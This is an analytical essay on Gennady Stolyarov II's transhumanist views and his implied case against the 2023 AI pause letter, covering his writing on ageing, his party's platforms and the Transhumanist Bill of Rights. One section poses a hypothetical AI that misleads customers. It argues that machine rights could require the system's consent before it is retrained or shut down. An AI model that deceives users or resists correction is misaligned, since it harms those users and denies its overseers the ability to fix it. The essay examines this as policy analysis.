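# Gennady Stolyarov II's transhumanist case against pausing AI development

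## Stolyarov's starting point: ageing as a problem for technology to solve (to 2016)

Gennady Stolyarov II is an American actuary and writer who has chaired the U.S. Transhumanist Party since November 2016. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death, and Stolyarov counts artificial intelligence among the technologies that will do this. He also expects technology to lower the risk of human extinction, whereas many people who worry about AI think it could cause extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stolyarov has published no known reply. His case against a pause is spread across years of writing about ageing, the positions his party adopted by vote, and a 2022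 essay in which he ranks AI well below nuclear weapons as a danger to humanity.

Stolyarov was born in Minsk in July 1987, moved to the United States at nine and studied at Hillsdale College in Michigan. He later became an actuary at Nevada's insurance regulator. Since 2002 he has edited an online magazine, *The Rational Argumentator*. He is best known for *Death is Wrong*, a children's book illustrated by his wife, Wendy, and first published in 2013. In it, Stolyarov (2014) traces his views to a conversation in Minsk when he was about four. His mother told him that everyone gets old and dies, and he answered that people should not. A year later, on a bench in the city's botanical garden, he promised himself he would "wage war on death".

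### Life extension and the singularity

Transhumanism became a distinct school of thought in the 1980s and had its own journals and organisations by the 1990s, according to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*. One of its central hopes is radical life extension, which means lengthening healthy life far beyond today's maximum. The longest life on record is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122. Stolyarov wants no fixed upper limit, but he does not promise invulnerability, because people who stopped ageing could still die in accidents.

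The technological singularity is a predicted period in which AI makes technological change too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He also asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, how they might survive it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. Adam Becker writes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), that Kurzweil expects AI to match everything a human can do by 2029. Kurzweil also expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

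Stolyarov adopted Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, but very little of Vinge's worry. Early in 2014 he described his greatest fear about the future as reaching 2045 and wondering where the singularity had gone. The fear was "not of technology running out of control or posing existential risks to humankind", as destinyland quoted him on Slashdot in *Transhumanist Children's Book Argues, "Death Is Wrong"* (2014). *Why I Wrote a Children's Book on Indefinite Life Extension*, published that January by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes the scene at more length. In it he is an old man in a world much like that of 2013, where the economy has decayed, "Luddism" has produced a maze of restrictions, and the young take him for a fantasist.

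This is the earliest clear sign of where he would stand on slowing AI down, nine years before the pause letter. But he only ranks two fears and does not argue that the first is unfounded. He was also promoting a book about ageing at the time.

### The argument, step by step

Stolyarov's argument begins with the claim that death is the worst harm. When Istvan (2013) asked him in *A Children's Book Ponders Death* why anyone should worry about death, Stolyarov replied that each individual's life is the greatest good, "as is self-evident to me", so death must be the greatest evil. Elsewhere he calls death a graver wrong than slavery because the dead person loses everything, including the memory of having lived.

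One reply, which goes back to Epicurus, is that a person who no longer exists cannot suffer a loss. Stolyarov does not name this argument, but much of the book serves as an answer to it by listing what a longer life would hold: several careers, journeys to other stars, more compositions than Telemann's three thousand. On this view, death harms people by depriving them of goods they would otherwise have had. This is a respectable position in philosophy, and it requires only the milder claim that most people's lives would have continued to be worth living. It also fits Wendy Stolyarov's wording better than the book's title does. She told TheBlaze's *Parent Quiz* (2014) that she would like death to become "optional for everyone", which suggests that she objects to involuntary death.

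Stolyarov next claims that ageing is a technical problem. He points first to organisms that show little or no decline with age, among them a clam that lived 507 years, a bristlecone pine more than 5,000 years old and a tiny jellyfish whose adults can revert to an infant form. These cases show that living things need not decay on the human timetable, but they are much weaker evidence that medicine can stop humans from decaying.

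Stolyarov cites laboratory experiments that extended animals' lives. Cynthia Kenyon doubled the lifespan of a worm by mutating one gene, Michael Rose bred fruit flies that lived four times as long as usual, and Andrzej Bartke engineered mice that lived nearly five years instead of the usual three. Stolyarov scales the mouse result up to an average human life of about 133 years. However, the animals in all three experiments carried the change from birth. The only experiment in the book that began with middle-aged animals was by Stephen Spindler, who restricted the diet of 19-month-old mice and got an average lifespan of about 3.7 years. By Stolyarov's own conversion, that would raise a 42-year-old's expected lifespan from 80 years to 99, an age many people already reach.

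What carries him from 99 to no limit is the work of Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing whom he discovered at seventeen. De Grey treats ageing as an accumulation of damage and sorts the damage into seven kinds:

- misshapen proteins that gather outside cells
- proteins outside cells that bind together and stop the cells working properly
- dysfunctional cells that poison their neighbours
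- waste that builds up inside cells
- mutations in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy
- mutations in the DNA of the nucleus, the worst of which lead to cancer
- the loss of cells that the body no longer replaces

Doctors would only need to know how to clear the damage every decade or so, not how it arises. In the book's example, a person starts treatment at 40, returns to the condition of a 25-year-old, and comes back ten years later, by which time the treatment has improved. Each treatment gives the person enough time to reach the next. In Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), de Grey had answered the common worry that this would only prolong frailty. He cited the Greek myth of Tithonus, whose lover won him eternal life but forgot to ask for eternal youth. De Grey argued that postponing death without postponing ageing is biomedically absurd, because being frail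 is itself dangerous.

Timing matters a great deal in this plan, because someone who dies a year before the first working treatments arrive misses a chance to live for centuries. In May 2016, Stolyarov wrote in IEET's *What would be the benefits of life extension?* that about 150,000 people die each day, some 100,000 of them from causes related to ageing. Bringing indefinite life extension forward by even a few days, he argued, would save hundreds of thousands of lives, and he thought that worth "even substantial costs". He had already written in the 2014 essay that the fewer barriers research meets, the sooner the treatments arrive and the more people live to use them.

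He thought the barriers were mostly cultural: religious objections, fear of overpopulation, and bioethicists such as Leon Kass who defend a natural lifespan. He also blamed the US Food and Drug Administration for approving treatments for individual diseases but not for ageing as a whole, a complaint his party later wrote into its platform. He believed most such barriers were unintentional.

When Stolyarov multiplies days by deaths, he assumes without saying so that a day gained in research brings the cure a day closer. This is true only if that piece of research was holding up the cure. When several lines of work run side by side, speeding up one that was not the slowest may save nobody.

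He did write about extinction in these years, and he thought longer lives would make it less likely. He argued that people who expected to be alive in several centuries would invest in asteroid defence, nuclear disarmament and settlements in space, and would live more prudently because they would have to bear the consequences. By the same reasoning, such people would have more cause for caution about dangerous technology, since they would have far more life to lose.

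### From a children's book to a party

Stolyarov wrote for children because he thought adults had learned to accept death when they were too young to give up the belief later. In early 2014 he and a campaign group, the Movement for Indefinite Life Extension, set out to raise $5,000 and give away 1,000 copies of the book, and they passed the fundraising target. TheBlaze reported about 90 donors, and IEET's *"Death is Wrong" Fundraiser* reported a single gift of $1,255 from the Life Extension Foundation, about a quarter of the total.

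Reviewers outside the movement were uneasy. Meghan Neal of *Motherboard* found the idea of grooming a generation to expect immortality "creepy", though she allowed that Stolyarov might have a point. Joelle Renstrom, in *Slate*, worried that children might grow up fearing both death and their own failure to fix it. A father made a similar complaint in a comment on Stolyarov's *Putting "Death is Wrong" in Children's Hands*, a progress report on the fundraiser. He wrote that a good fairy tale teaches a child that the means of recovery lie within, whereas this book places them with adults the child cannot influence, which is "a recipe for anxiety".

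Stolyarov answered that he had no children but remembered his own childhood in detail, and that he had written the book he would have relished as a child. He added that children are exposed everywhere to the case for accepting death and ought to hear the other side before making up their minds. This supports presenting the idea to children but does little to answer the worry about anxiety, because his evidence is his own unusual childhood. He had decided at five to defeat death and drew energy from the decision.

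On 31 August 2015 Stolyarov and Wendy founded the Nevada Transhumanist Party, partly to help Zoltan Istvan, the writer who had interviewed him in 2013 and was now running for president as a transhumanist. In *Why Transhumanists Should Not Endorse the Two Party System*, Stolyarov (2015) explained that the party would field no candidates in the foreseeable future. Its purpose was to change public opinion until any elected official would have to "respect the transhumanist vision and do nothing to impede it". Stolyarov had voted Libertarian in 2008 and 2012, and this aim was broadly libertarian too, since he chiefly asked governments not to interfere.

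### The part he gives to AI

AI has a small role in *Death Is Wrong*. The wonders a long-lived reader might meet include talking robots that pass for human, tiny robots that repair the body, space elevators and underwater cities. In the book's discussion of how people will defeat ageing, the nearest thing to AI is the advice to lend a home computer to projects that calculate how proteins fold. Stolyarov later gave AI a larger part. In 2019 he told a podcast by the media company OZY that radical life extension would come from a combination of nanotechnology, robotics, AI and cellular repair. A year later he told *WIRED Middle East* that he hoped to see the upper limit on lifespan disappear within 20 to 30 years, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2045.

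He does not think progress towards that date is automatic. In *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, he wrote that humanity had been on the verge of a "Transhuman Era" around 2015, until political polarisation, the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine derailed it. He thought the stagnation he had feared in 2014 had partly come about, and he blamed politics for it.

Stolyarov's picture of people joining with machines is more conservative than Kurzweil's talk of merging suggests. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) describes the two main routes transhumanists discuss: uploading a mind to a computer and gradually replacing the nervous system with artificial parts. In *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* (2013), Stolyarov rejected any version of uploading that kills the body, calling it about the most counterproductive thing a person who wants to go on living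 could do. He told OZY that the key was "a certain continuity of bodily processes", so that each new part fits into an organism that stays alive throughout.

Some transhumanists think this preference is a mistake. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that replacing a brain piece by piece and copying it all at once are equivalent for personal identity, so anyone who trusts the first should trust the second. Stolyarov does not need to refute this argument to justify his caution, because for someone whose whole aim is to avoid ceasing to exist, doubt about surviving the copying is reason enough to choose gradual replacement.

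He also rejects the fear that enhancement would divide humanity into masters and servants. In September 2014 he told Frank Swain of BBC Future that people would extend their abilities in different directions, producing great variety rather than a single hierarchy with the augmented at the top. This prediction assumes that the technologies become widely available.

### AI and ageing research since then

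Stolyarov's later argument depends on AI bringing treatments for ageing closer. One of the best tests so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of later life that scars the lungs until breathing fails. Insilico Medicine, whose founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, has pledged his wealth to extending healthy life, used AI to find the drug's biological target and design the molecule. proto.life's *Alex Zhavoronkov Live Long and Prosper* (2022) reported that the company went from searching for a target to the first human trials in just 30 months.

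Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, against 71 per cent on placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The margins of error overlap because the groups were so small, and the researchers called for larger and longer trials.

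This result supports the claim that AI can speed up drug discovery, but it does little to show that AI can extend lifespan. The trial lasted three months, concerned one disease and measured breathing. Even a drug that stopped lung fibrosis altogether would leave the rest of the body ageing as before. The AI was specialised software, and its part in the project was over before GPT-4 existed, so the result cannot show what medicine would lose if laboratories stopped training larger general models.

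Testing in people had taken longer than the 30-month AI-assisted stage by the time the phase 2a results appeared. Phase 1 was already under way in November 2022, 31 months before those results, and the bigger trials were still to come. Treatments for ageing itself would take even longer to test. The schedule in *Death Is Wrong* has patients returning every ten years, and doctors would need decades to learn whether those patients were living longer, however quickly an AI system designed the therapy.

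## What the party adopted on AI: technology, weapons and rights for machines (2016 to 2020)

Stolyarov took over the U.S. Transhumanist Party from Zoltan Istvan, who had founded it in 2014 and whose presidential campaign had just earned 95 write-in votes. The party had no prospect of winning office, but by 2020 it had adopted specific positions on AI, and Stolyarov had added others to the platform of its Nevada branch. These positions include a ban on one use of AI and legal rights for self-aware machines.

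### How the party makes policy

The party's founding platform was Istvan's 20-point plan. In the third point, he called for stronger government policies against existential risk, meaning any risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. He listed AI first among these risks, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. He also expected robots and software to take most jobs within about 30 years, and proposed a universal basic income in response.

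Under Stolyarov, the party adopted a constitution with three core ideals that no vote can change: significant life extension through science and technology, a culture of reason and secular values, and the use of science and technology to reduce existential risks. Members decide the rest of the platform by electronic ballot. They can object to a proposal during an exposure period, and then they rank the options in order of preference. If no option has a majority of first choices, the party repeatedly eliminates the least popular one and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices until one option has a majority. Six rounds of voting in 2017 produced 82 planks, the platform's numbered positions.

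The party had only 1,000 members in July 2018, and 296 of them could not vote in American elections. *Against Hypocrisy*, which says one plank will put off young socialists, describes the platform as the direct result of members' votes and suggests holding new votes to update it.

Under the Nevada Transhumanist Party's *Constitution and Bylaws*, by contrast, Stolyarov is chief executive for life or until he resigns, and he can amend the platform at his sole discretion. The Nevada platform is therefore a better guide to what he endorses than to what members want. Still, the Nevada and national platforms share a good deal of wording. The Nevada plank against winner-take-all elections, which he issued in November 2016, matches the national one he quoted in a 2024 statement, except for the party's name. In the version of the Nevada platform he filed in August 2020, several planks concern AI or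 the speed of research. He has amended the platform since then, for instance in July 2024, when he exempted necessities from its proposed sales tax.

### Technologies to support and technologies to oppose

In Section XVII, the Nevada party supports all emerging technologies that could improve the human condition. The section includes AI in the middle of a long list, with 3D printing, vertical farming and rapid transit, and doesn't treat it differently from the others.

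Stolyarov added some exceptions in October 2015, in Section XXVIII. He writes that the vast majority of technologies are beneficial but that a minority could do harm. His examples of the harmful ones are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the National Security Agency's mass-surveillance systems, and the Transportation Security Administration's X-ray body scanners. He does not include AI. He generally opposes only the harmful applications of a technology, because people cannot unlearn the knowledge behind it and can still use it peacefully.

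He is stricter about pathogens. The party opposes engineering new ones, or reviving old ones, if a laboratory might be unable to contain them. It objects to this research even before anyone has been harmed and even when the researchers mean well. Many supporters of a pause reason similarly about AI, because they think developers may create a system they cannot contain. Stolyarov needs a reason to think AI is different if he is to accept the pathogen rule and reject a pause. The Nevada platform doesn't give one, though his 2022 essay does.

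Section XXXVI, from June 2018, deals directly with existential risk. The party encourages "every reasonable precaution", notes that many of the risks are natural, and holds that the strongest safeguards come from the "responsible development of protective technologies". Unlike Istvan's third point, the section does not name AI as a danger or present government policy as the remedy.

The claim about protective technology is convincing for asteroids, which are a danger whatever people invent. It is harder to apply to risks that technology creates, because protection may come too late if the dangerous system is invented first. Slowing work on that system is one way to have the protection ready in time. "Responsible development" could include slowing down, but the plank does not specify whether it does.

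### Weapons, voting districts and human judgement

The party's clearest restriction on AI is Section LX, which Stolyarov added in August 2020. The party opposes the development or deployment of any weapon that can kill or injure people without an explicit human command "in every specific instance". The person who gives the command must be closely familiar with the circumstances, and no algorithm or predictive model may replace that person. The party also supports the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons.

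This demanding rule would forbid an officer from approving a type of target and then letting a drone choose which targets of that type to strike, because no person would have ordered each strike. It would also forbid a warship's automatic defences from firing on a crewed aircraft before a sailor could decide whether to fire.

Stolyarov therefore accepts banning an application of AI, even at the development stage, but this does not commit him to a pause. Section LX covers machines that can autonomously hurt people in war, and a company can obey it while training a language model of any size. A pause would restrict the training itself, whatever its purpose. But someone who supports Section LX cannot object to a pause simply because it holds back a technology, and has to argue about what the pause would prevent and what would be lost.

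In Section LII, by contrast, the party would give machines more authority by having an automated system, such as an AI designed for the task, redraw voting districts to keep political parties from doing so. The two planks are compatible, since politicians who draw districts have an interest in the result, whereas a soldier's judgement may be the last protection a civilian has. However, someone has to choose the criteria the system follows, such as compact districts or close contests, and the plank does not specify who, even though the choice can favour one side.

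In 2021 YouTube took down one of the party's online discussions and rejected an appeal, although the party strongly favoured vaccines and had said so in the discussion. In a note that Stolyarov posted, the party blamed "unintelligent and unaccountable algorithms" and suspected that no human had seriously looked at the case. The complaint was partly that the software was not intelligent enough, which fits his later view that more sophisticated technology is safer.

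### Drug approval and the cost of delay

Section LVI, from June 2018, concerns medicine, but it shows how Stolyarov thinks about delay. The party would let companies sell drugs and treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, possibly with a strong warning label and a signed consent form. It calls this reform the top political priority for advocates of indefinite life extension. Many treatments take 10 to 15 years to get approved, so the party estimates that the reform alone could make indefinite life extension possible over a decade sooner.

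That estimate counts nearly all of the approval period as waste, but much of the time goes on trials, which a company needs to find out whether its treatment works. The party expects open sale to produce data more quickly and reliably. However, people who buy an experimental drug choose to take it, often because they are very ill, and there is no comparison group like the placebo patients in the rentosertib trial. By August 2020 Stolyarov had added Section LXXXV, which would abolish the FDA and replace it with a Radical Life Extension Administration. The new body would still expect products to pass "affordable safety testing" before sale.

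If the party's estimate is right, a short pause in AI training looks like a minor obstacle to indefinite life extension. By that estimate, drug approval delays life extension about twenty times as long as the pause letter's six-month minimum would, even if each month of the pause caused a full month's delay. A pause could last much longer, though, and Stolyarov's argument is stronger against an open-ended one.

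### A regulator who distrusts regulation

Stolyarov mostly distrusts regulations that make people ask permission. In Section III, the Nevada party wants research into disease, ageing and human augmentation to be fully lawful as long as nobody is physically harmed without consent or defrauded. He acted on this principle in May 2019, when he co-hosted a forum on cyborgs and transhumanism at the Nevada legislature. A bill's sponsor there had proposed banning voluntary microchip implants. Stolyarov wrote in The Rational Argumentator that the forum had enabled an amendment removing the ban.

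He objects much less to public spending. The earlier Nevada planks required any increase in funding for disease research to come with a larger cut in military spending. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, he called for $100 billion a year for research on ageing, without that condition. He also proposed a basic income of at least $1,000 a month during the outbreak and federal money to keep new hospitals open.

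Stolyarov himself worked as a regulator. In February 2020, The Markup (2020), an American news outlet that investigates technology, published an analysis with Consumer Reports of a pricing algorithm that the insurer Allstate had proposed in Maryland. Allstate had calculated what each of its 93,000 customers there ought to pay, and wanted to use the algorithm to move them towards the new prices. The algorithm would have raised prices by up to 20 per cent for customers who already paid the most, but by at most 5 per cent for customers with cheaper policies who were due equally large increases. It capped discounts at half a per cent, so a man whom Allstate was overcharging by $3,772 every six months would have saved $26. Maryland's regulators rejected the plan as discriminatory.

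Stolyarov, then a lead actuary at the Nevada Division of Insurance, told The Markup that secrecy and complexity prevent drivers from knowing how to keep their premiums low. He said that if behaviour in another part of life affects premiums in a way people cannot anticipate, a seemingly innocuous decision could lead to "a cascade of financial consequences".

This complaint is consistent with his principles, since customers cannot meaningfully consent to a pricing rule they know nothing about. It also applies to AI more widely. The Allstate algorithm would have cost people money while working as the company intended, and outsiders learned how it worked only because Maryland's regulators had demanded thousands of pages of documents. Even regulators with such powers miss things. Louisiana's chief actuary said his office did not know half the models' names. Allstate listed Nevada in 2016 among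 the states where it used such a model, but Nevada officials said that to the best of their knowledge it never had. The Nevada party's 2020 platform does not place a comparable duty on AI developers to show regulators how their systems work.

### The Transhumanist Bill of Rights

Zoltan Istvan wrote the first version of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights during his presidential campaign and posted it on the wall of the US Capitol on 14 December 2015. In a later account, *Transhumanist Bill of Rights*, he dates the event a month earlier and admits that some spectators thought it was a joke and that the paper did not stick well.

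Istvan's Version 1.0 had six articles. Article 1 granted human beings, "sentient artificial intelligences", cyborgs and other advanced life forms the right to end involuntary suffering, improve themselves and live indefinitely. Article 3 granted them morphological freedom, the right to do what they want with their own bodies or intelligence as long as they hurt nobody else. Article 4 required them to take every reasonable precaution against existential risks, starting with "rogue artificial intelligence".

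He took rights for machines seriously. In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), he imagined what Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, might one day demand. She might want to bear a human child using an artificial womb, make a pilgrimage to Mecca, or marry Han, another of the company's robots.

Under Stolyarov, members rewrote the document by proposing articles and ranking alternative wordings. *Wired* published version 2.0 in August 2018. Version 3.0 followed in December with 43 articles. It uses "sentient entity" as the general term for a being that may hold rights, biological or not. The party distinguishes seven levels of sentience, and rights begin at level 5. An entity at that level is "lucid", meaning aware of its own awareness. An animal that feels pain but never reflects on that pain would presumably not qualify.

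Article I of version 3.0 grants rights to sentient entities without distinction of any kind, including by "biological or non-biological origins". Article XXV prohibits slavery and involuntary servitude, and Stolyarov stressed in 2024 that it allows no exceptions. The party also opens its membership to "any being capable of logical reasoning and of the expression of political ...", and the Nevada constitution mentions sentient artificial intellects and intelligent extraterrestrials. For now, the national party checks that "non-sentient bots" do not vote in its ballots.

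### An AI that its developer wants to change

Suppose a company has trained an AI system that reaches level 5. The system answers questions for paying customers but has begun to mislead them, so the company wants to retrain it. Article I gives the system the same rights as a person, and Article XXV forbids the company from making it work against its will. In his 2024 statement, Stolyarov similarly wrote that prison work programmes should be voluntary.

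Retraining is harder to justify than assigning work. Under version 1.0, morphological freedom covers a being's intelligence as well as its body, and version 3.0 keeps the principle. The company would therefore need the system's consent before changing how it thinks. Deleting the system would end a life that Article 1 of the original Bill allowed it to prolong indefinitely. Switching it off and keeping a copy is less clear. The system could later resume where it had stopped, but it might still need to consent first, as a patient normally does before an anaesthetic.

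The company could reply that morphological freedom ends where it harms others, and that the customers were being harmed. If the system were dangerous enough, the company could also appeal to the duty to prevent existential risk. It is unclear how much danger would justify forced retraining. Courts can use medical evidence and a long record of earlier cases to decide when doctors may treat someone against their will, but nothing similar exists for machines.

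All of this depends on whether the system is lucid, and the Bill contains no agreed test for that. A language model can produce fluent sentences about its own awareness because it has learned from the writing of people who describe theirs. A developer can also train it to deny being aware. Its statements are therefore poor evidence either way. The company also has a financial reason to conclude that the system falls below level 5.

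The Bill is more compatible with a pause than one might expect. Stopping the training of a future system takes no rights away from a sentient entity, because the entity does not exist yet, whereas retraining a finished system might take rights away. If developers could not freely correct a system once it became lucid, they would have more reason to get it right beforehand and to learn how to recognise lucidity. Stolyarov is not known to have drawn this conclusion. He could reply that a delay also harms people who are ageing now, since the original Bill classifies involuntary ageing as a disease and requires governments to fight it.

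### Critics of the Bill

Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer and long-standing critic of transhumanism, attacked the Bill in October 2018. In The American Spectator's *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs*, he called the transhumanist future authoritarian and "anti-human" and warned that it would "coercively bankrupt the world economy". He also objected that the Bill would damage human exceptionalism, the belief that human beings have a unique moral status. Karl Stephan agreed with much of this in MercatorNet's *The transhumanist bill of goods* and shared Smith's worry that transhumanists in power would create a communist-like society.

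The comparison with communism is weak. The Nevada platform names Stalinism and Maoism among the doctrines the party opposes, and Article VII of version 3.0 leaves open whether governments or private firms should provide universal health care. The charge of authoritarianism is stronger. Article 2 of the original Bill forbade, "under penalty of law", any cultural, ethnic or religious perspective in government policy from impeding life-extension science. That would threaten voters and officials with punishment for acting on their beliefs, but it would not obviously have outlawed a pause for safety reasons.

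Stolyarov responds to the concern about cost by arguing that technology will make the promised goods cheap. In *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, Stolyarov (2019) argues that most social problems come from scarcity of material resources and time, and that emerging technologies can greatly reduce both. His party therefore advocates developing these technologies faster. This answers Smith only if the abundance arrives before the promised goods have to be paid for. It also gives Stolyarov another reason to dislike a slowdown, because much of what his party promises depends on technology that does not exist yet.

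In their criticism, the journalists Michael Cook and Jasper Hamill misread the right to end involuntary suffering as a right to euthanasia. Stolyarov explained that it referred to the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering itself for those who want this. BioEdge's *Magna Carta for transhumanists* makes a more practical objection, that some of the entities concerned do not yet exist and no state has any interest in enforcing their rights.

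The sociologist Steve Fuller is friendlier and has praised the central place of morphological freedom in the Bill. But he thinks the party is too critical of the US Department of Defense, which he regards as a possible ally in human enhancement and in reducing existential risk. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (2016), he connects the Bill with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who argued that the same equations of self-regulation can describe humans, animals and machines.

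The Nevada platform's general case for cutting military budgets is that disease kills far more people than war and the money would do more good in medicine. This is reasonable for ordinary wars, but it does not address Fuller's argument about existential risk, because the number of people a danger has killed so far is poor evidence of whether it could kill everyone at once.

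## Nuclear weapons, AI and the 2023 call for a pause (2022 to 2023)

Stolyarov's main statement about the danger of AI is one paragraph in *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, an essay he wrote while Russia was making nuclear threats over its war in Ukraine. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Such a filter would explain why astronomers have found no sign of one. Stolyarov thought humanity was facing its own filter that year. He gave ten reasons for believing that if humanity got through 2022 without a nuclear war, it would never again face so much danger of its own making.

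His fifth reason is that AI and nanotechnology will never be as great an existential risk as nuclear weapons. He argues that they work in much more sophisticated ways, which leaves "many more places along the chain of events" where people could prevent a disaster. He adds that future AI will be "smart", and therefore safer, whereas nuclear weapons are "dumb" and enormously destructive. He makes this argument in three sentences and gives no example of an AI failure or of anyone stopping one.

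On the last day of 2019, he recorded a list of goals for the 2020s. He wanted half of all vehicles to have at least level 2 autonomy, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises, because he considered road deaths a travesty. Such a car is close to an example of his argument, since the software prevents some crashes and the driver can take over when it fails. In the same list, he asked the world to halve its nuclear stockpiles.

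Similarly, he ranks climate change below nuclear war because it will unfold over decades, giving people time to respond. He worries most about harm that arrives too fast for anyone to correct. He might defend his party's opposition to research on pathogens that could escape from a laboratory on the same grounds, since nobody can switch off a virus once it is loose.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranks the risks in the opposite order. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, according to New Space Economy. Ord can rank nuclear war this low without thinking it unlikely, because a war that killed billions might still leave survivors who could rebuild. Stolyarov treats nuclear war and extinction as nearly the same event. His party, the U.S. Transhumanist Party, was also familiar with the opposing view of AI. In February 2021 it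 discussed a recent debate between David J. Kelley and Connor Leahy on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, threatens human existence.

### How the essay's forecasts turned out

The essay's clearest dated forecast was wrong. Stolyarov thought Vladimir Putin was too ill to stay in office for long, and expected his regime to "atrophy by 2025" provided the West did not try to overthrow him. He hoped that more humane politicians would then begin nuclear disarmament. Instead, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023. Putin won another six-year term in March 2024 and was still president at the end of 2025.

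Stolyarov had revised his timetable by then. In *What Needs to Happen to Save Civilization by 2025*, Stolyarov (2023) told a conference that September that humanity was "not out of the Great Filter yet". He dated the filter's start to November 2019, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and supposed, without explaining why, that its midpoint was July 2022. That put the earliest exit in March 2025. He also placed the peak of the danger in October and November 2022. If the midpoint was instead mid-November, the earliest exit would be November 2025.

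Leaving the filter in March 2025 also depended on four conditions: a vaccine or cure that worked against every variant of COVID, a cure for long COVID, a negotiated peace in Ukraine, and lower tension between the United States and both Russia and China. The world had met none of them by then. In *Overcoming Polarization Through Transhumanism*, Stolyarov (2024) still listed the threat of a nuclear world war. In March 2026 the U.S. Transhumanist Party held a discussion called *Does the War with Iran Imperil a Transhumanist Future?*, whose questions included where the war left humanity within the filter.

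His claim that existential risk will decline "with each peaceful year" is harder to check. One of his goals for the 2020s was a single year without any war, including insurgencies and terrorist attacks, and no year has yet met that standard. He argues that peace gives people time to invent protection against asteroids, supervolcanoes and the unforeseen effects of new technology. But it also gives them time to invent new dangers, so risk falls only if protection develops faster than those dangers.

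Stolyarov's misjudgment of Putin's health is a reason to discount the word "never" in his writing about AI, where he used it with equal confidence and much less argument. It does not refute what he wrote about AI.

### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems, which was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write and implement shared safety rules for advanced AI. Other AI development, including work on smaller or specialised systems, could have continued.

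They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that this point had come. The letter had over 1,100 signatories on 29 March, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. No major laboratory paused.

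Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of AI chips and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would be ready to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. He blamed a collective action problem in which many researchers expect a catastrophe but carry on because they think others would continue without them.

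In the article, Yudkowsky wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Stolyarov ranks the two dangers in the opposite order. Yudkowsky also said he might exempt AI that was trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and could not talk or plan, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. That exemption could have allowed some of the AI research Stolyarov most wants to continue.

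### What Stolyarov did in response

Stolyarov has no known published reply to the letter or to Yudkowsky, though he may have discussed them in one of his party's many recorded conversations. He did not mention AI in his September 2023 talk on threats to civilisation, given less than six months after the letter appeared. For the probability of nuclear war, however, one of his slides used a warning from Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

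In the 2024 talk, Stolyarov listed AI among the technologies that remove limits on human life. He recommended that transhumanists use generative AI to train volunteers "while remaining wary of the technologies' limitations", a caution that the software may not be good enough.

Stolyarov's case against a pause has to be inferred from what he wrote on other subjects. He thinks AI is a smaller danger than nuclear war and that people will have many chances to correct it. He expects new technology to reduce the remaining existential risks, and he thinks about 100,000 people die for each day that a cure for ageing is delayed. Someone with all of these views will probably oppose a pause, although Stolyarov could still accept a short one as a reasonable precaution. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the conclusion he leaves unstated, arguing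 that because nuclear war is the acute danger, people should promote technological progress, especially AI, to leave the dangerous period as soon as possible.

### Do people get more chances to intervene?

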